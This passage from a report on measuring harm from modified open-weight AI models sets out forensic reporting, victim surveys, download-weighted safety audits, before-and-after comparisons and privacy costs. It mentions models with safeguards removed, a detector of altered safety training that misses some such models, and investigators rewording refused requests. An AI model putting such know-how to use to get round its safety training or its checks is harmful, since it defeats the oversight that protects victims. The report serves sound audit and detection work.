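The second method judges whether two conversations come from the same source, which could keep investigators from counting one scam campaign as hundreds of separate cases. In a test on real conversations with suspected scammers, it rated a pair from the same account as more alike than a pair from different accounts about 87 per cent of the time.

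### Forensic reports

Police and security firms could record the same four facts in every case involving AI: the original model and version, whether anyone had changed its weights or only the software around it, who made the change, and whether the original model refuses the same request. Most case records lack this last fact, which allows a comparison with the original model. An investigator would give the original model the offender's request several times, reword it in simple ways if the model refused, and then try other tools that were available at the time.

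Nobody should run that test for child sexual abuse images. Investigators can instead check whether the offender had an adapter trained on pictures of the victim.

Modified models found on seized computers can be a misleading measure of harm. A computer may hold a dozen models, and finding one whose safeguards have been removed does not show that the offender used it for the crime. Police also examine some kinds of offender more often than others, so a rise in modified models on seized computers could come from a change in police priorities.

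Investigators shouldn't rely on the name a service gives for its model either. Fang and colleagues found that seven of the 28 paid model connections they checked, across six platforms, gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. After a one-time setup, checking even GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, so investigators could afford routine checks.

### Repeated victim surveys

Surveys can find victims who never contacted the police, a charity or a journalist. The 11-country study of children that the IWF cites did so for sexual deepfakes. To show a trend, researchers would have to ask the same questions of a new random sample every year or two.

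Surveys of deepfake abuse need large samples to detect small changes. With 4,000 people in each survey, a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent would mean 60 victims instead of 40, a difference barely larger than chance would plausibly produce. Reports can rise even when abuse does not, because people may become more likely to recognise or disclose abuse as they hear more about deepfakes. Surveys also miss victims who never learn that a fake image of them exists.

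Victims seldom know which model an offender used, so a survey can only count victims. Researchers would have to combine that count with forensic reports to estimate how many cases involved modified models. If a survey found 200,000 victims and offenders had used modified models in 30 per cent of a representative sample of investigated cases, the estimate would be 60,000 victims. The method suits image abuse and fraud better than hacking, because hacking victims are often companies that do not want to admit they were attacked.

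### Safety audits of random samples

A regulator could draw a random sample of derivatives each year and test each one alongside its original. A model's chance of selection should be proportional to its downloads, because a simple random sample would consist mostly of models that hardly anyone downloads. The share of sampled models that fail would then estimate the share of downloads that go to unsafe models.

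In Longpre and colleagues' data, 21 per cent of downloads went to fine-tuned models and 7 per cent to models that had been modified at least twice. A sample of 500 models from that data, weighted by downloads, would include about 105 fine-tuned models and about 35 modified at least twice. Small technical tools dominate downloads overall, so the sample should cover only models that could plausibly be misused, such as chat and image models.

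The list from which auditors draw the sample matters as much as the weighting. Han and Takahashi found derivatives through their tags and kept those whose descriptions mentioned certain terms related to fine-tuning or safety. That suits a comparison of well-documented models, but it misses models without descriptions, which may include those from careless developers.

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and type of modification were empty. They trained software to predict the missing entries from each model's settings file and tags. This raised the number of family lines whose modifications they could trace from about 32,000 to 132,000, and fine-tuning turned out to be much more common than the original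 records suggested. Some of the predictions will be wrong, but a sample drawn only from complete records would probably contain too few fine-tuned models.

Auditors also need to know how small a change their tests can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent after fine-tuning. If each figure came from 1,000 answers, the rise would be from four misaligned answers to nine, which could easily be chance. Auditors would need about 2,100 answers from each model to barely distinguish the difference from chance, and mistakes by the automatic judge would add noise.

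The study behind that example produced a series of models with known faults by fine-tuning them on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Auditors could use the same approach to find the smallest loss of safety that their tests reliably detect. A test for the hospital supplier's summariser should at least distinguish a model trained on sound advice from one trained on slightly bad advice.

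Quicker checks for altered safety training are not yet dependable. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) tested a 10-to-40-second check that measures how clearly a model's internal activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It classified only 10 of 14 models correctly. One model advertised as "uncensored" had activations that looked like those of a model with intact safety training, but it complied with almost every harmful request. Auditors therefore still have to ask models harmful questions and read or grade the answers, which takes more computing. Taraghi and colleagues started from a list of 834,963 models but wrote that studying much larger models or many more configurations would have required too many resources.

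An audit weighted by downloads would miss most models made to depict private individuals, so these need a separate sample that ignores downloads. Researchers can judge these models by their descriptions, as Hawkins and colleagues did. Both audits measure what people could do with the models, so they could show a rise in unsafe derivatives even if harm had not increased.

### Before-and-after comparisons

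The release of a new modification tool or a powerful original model, or the removal of a popular modified model, creates a natural experiment. Analysts can compare a harm that the event should affect with a similar harm that it should not. In a hypothetical case, a website removes a safety-stripped model that fraudsters use. Over the next three months, AI-assisted fraud falls from 100 cases a month to 80, while another type of fraud that does not use AI falls from 100 to 95. If the two would otherwise have moved together, the removal prevented about 15 cases a month, and the other 5 would have disappeared anyway.

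Websites tend to remove a model when it attracts attention, which may be when misuse is at its peak, so cases might have fallen even without the removal. Harm may also dip for a few weeks and return as users find copies elsewhere, so analysts need to follow the figures for at least several months.

New tools for stripping safeguards may give clearer results than takedowns. If a tool works on some model families but not others, misuse of the first group should grow faster after the tool appears. The release of a stronger original model, such as GLM-5.3, is the hardest event to interpret because attackers may use it unmodified.

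Before they see the data, analysts should publish the comparison group, the time period and the size of change that would count as a result. Otherwise they could try many combinations and report the one that fits their expectations.

### Results that would count for or against the forecast

| Method | Result in favour of the forecast | Result against it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry tests | Derivatives are behind a growing number of harms, after correcting for better tracing | The number stays level or falls after the same correction | Model-sharing websites, companies that run models, and police who have seized files |
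| Forensic reports | The number of cases in which the original refused and the offender had no easy alternative rises | Originals or other tools would usually have done the same | Police and security firms |
| Victim surveys | More people report harm, and the part due to modified models does not shrink | The estimated number of victims of modified models stays level or falls | Statistics offices, charities and researchers |
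| Weighted safety audits | A growing share of downloads goes to derivatives that are less safe than their originals | That share shrinks, or the originals prove equally unsafe | Hugging Face for full download logs, and auditors for test results |
| Before-and-after comparisons | Harm rises after a new modification tool appears, or falls after a takedown, compared with similar harms | Harm does not change, because users already had other tools | Websites for dates and downloads, police and charities for monthly cases |
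| Records of use | Harm grows faster than use, if the forecast meant harm per use | Harm grows more slowly than use | Hugging Face and companies that run models |

Forensic reports would be the most informative single source because they can show both which model was used and what difference its modification made. A weighted audit would be the easiest to start because it doesn't require access to victims or criminal investigations.

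### Privacy and cost

Williams and colleagues warned that making upstream developers monitor modifications could encourage widespread surveillance, particularly if they had to store chat logs for long periods. Those logs could include patients' notes from the hospital supplier or a journalist's conversations with a source. Broad logging would also mostly record people who use supervised services and miss those who run open-weight models privately.

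Most of the methods need much less information. A forensic report can record which model was used and whether the original version refused the request, without storing the conversation or the victim's name. Hugging Face could publish download totals for each type of derivative without identifying users. In some cases investigators would still handle intimate images and private messages, which would need strict limits on who could see them and how long they could be kept.

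Williams and colleagues point to an EU rule that requires food businesses to be able to identify who supplied a product and whom they sold it to. A similar rule could require downstream developers to record which original model they used and how they modified it, so that a regulator could trace the modified model after a serious incident. The hospital supplier could write this record in an afternoon. Someone who anonymously publishes a model with its safeguards removed would probably ignore the rule, so it would produce better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

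Checking models takes less time and specialist labor than investigating cases. At two minutes per model, Bin Adil and Aamir's software would take one computer about 12 years to scan 3.19 million models, but 100 computers could do it in about six weeks. A single criminal investigation can take longer than six weeks and require specialists who have other work to do. However, the software can read only some file formats, and its reference collection covers only 37 original language models.

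A random sample would keep the cost down and leave most victims and developers out of the inquiry. If investigators thoroughly examined 400 randomly chosen cases each year and found modified models in 30 per cent, the true share would probably lie between about 25 and 35 per cent, which is precise enough to detect a large change. This range assumes that investigators can identify the model in every case. If they could not identify it in 100 of the 400, the share could be anywhere from 30 to 55 per cent even before allowing for chance, so tracing the models in those cases would improve the estimate more than adding new cases.
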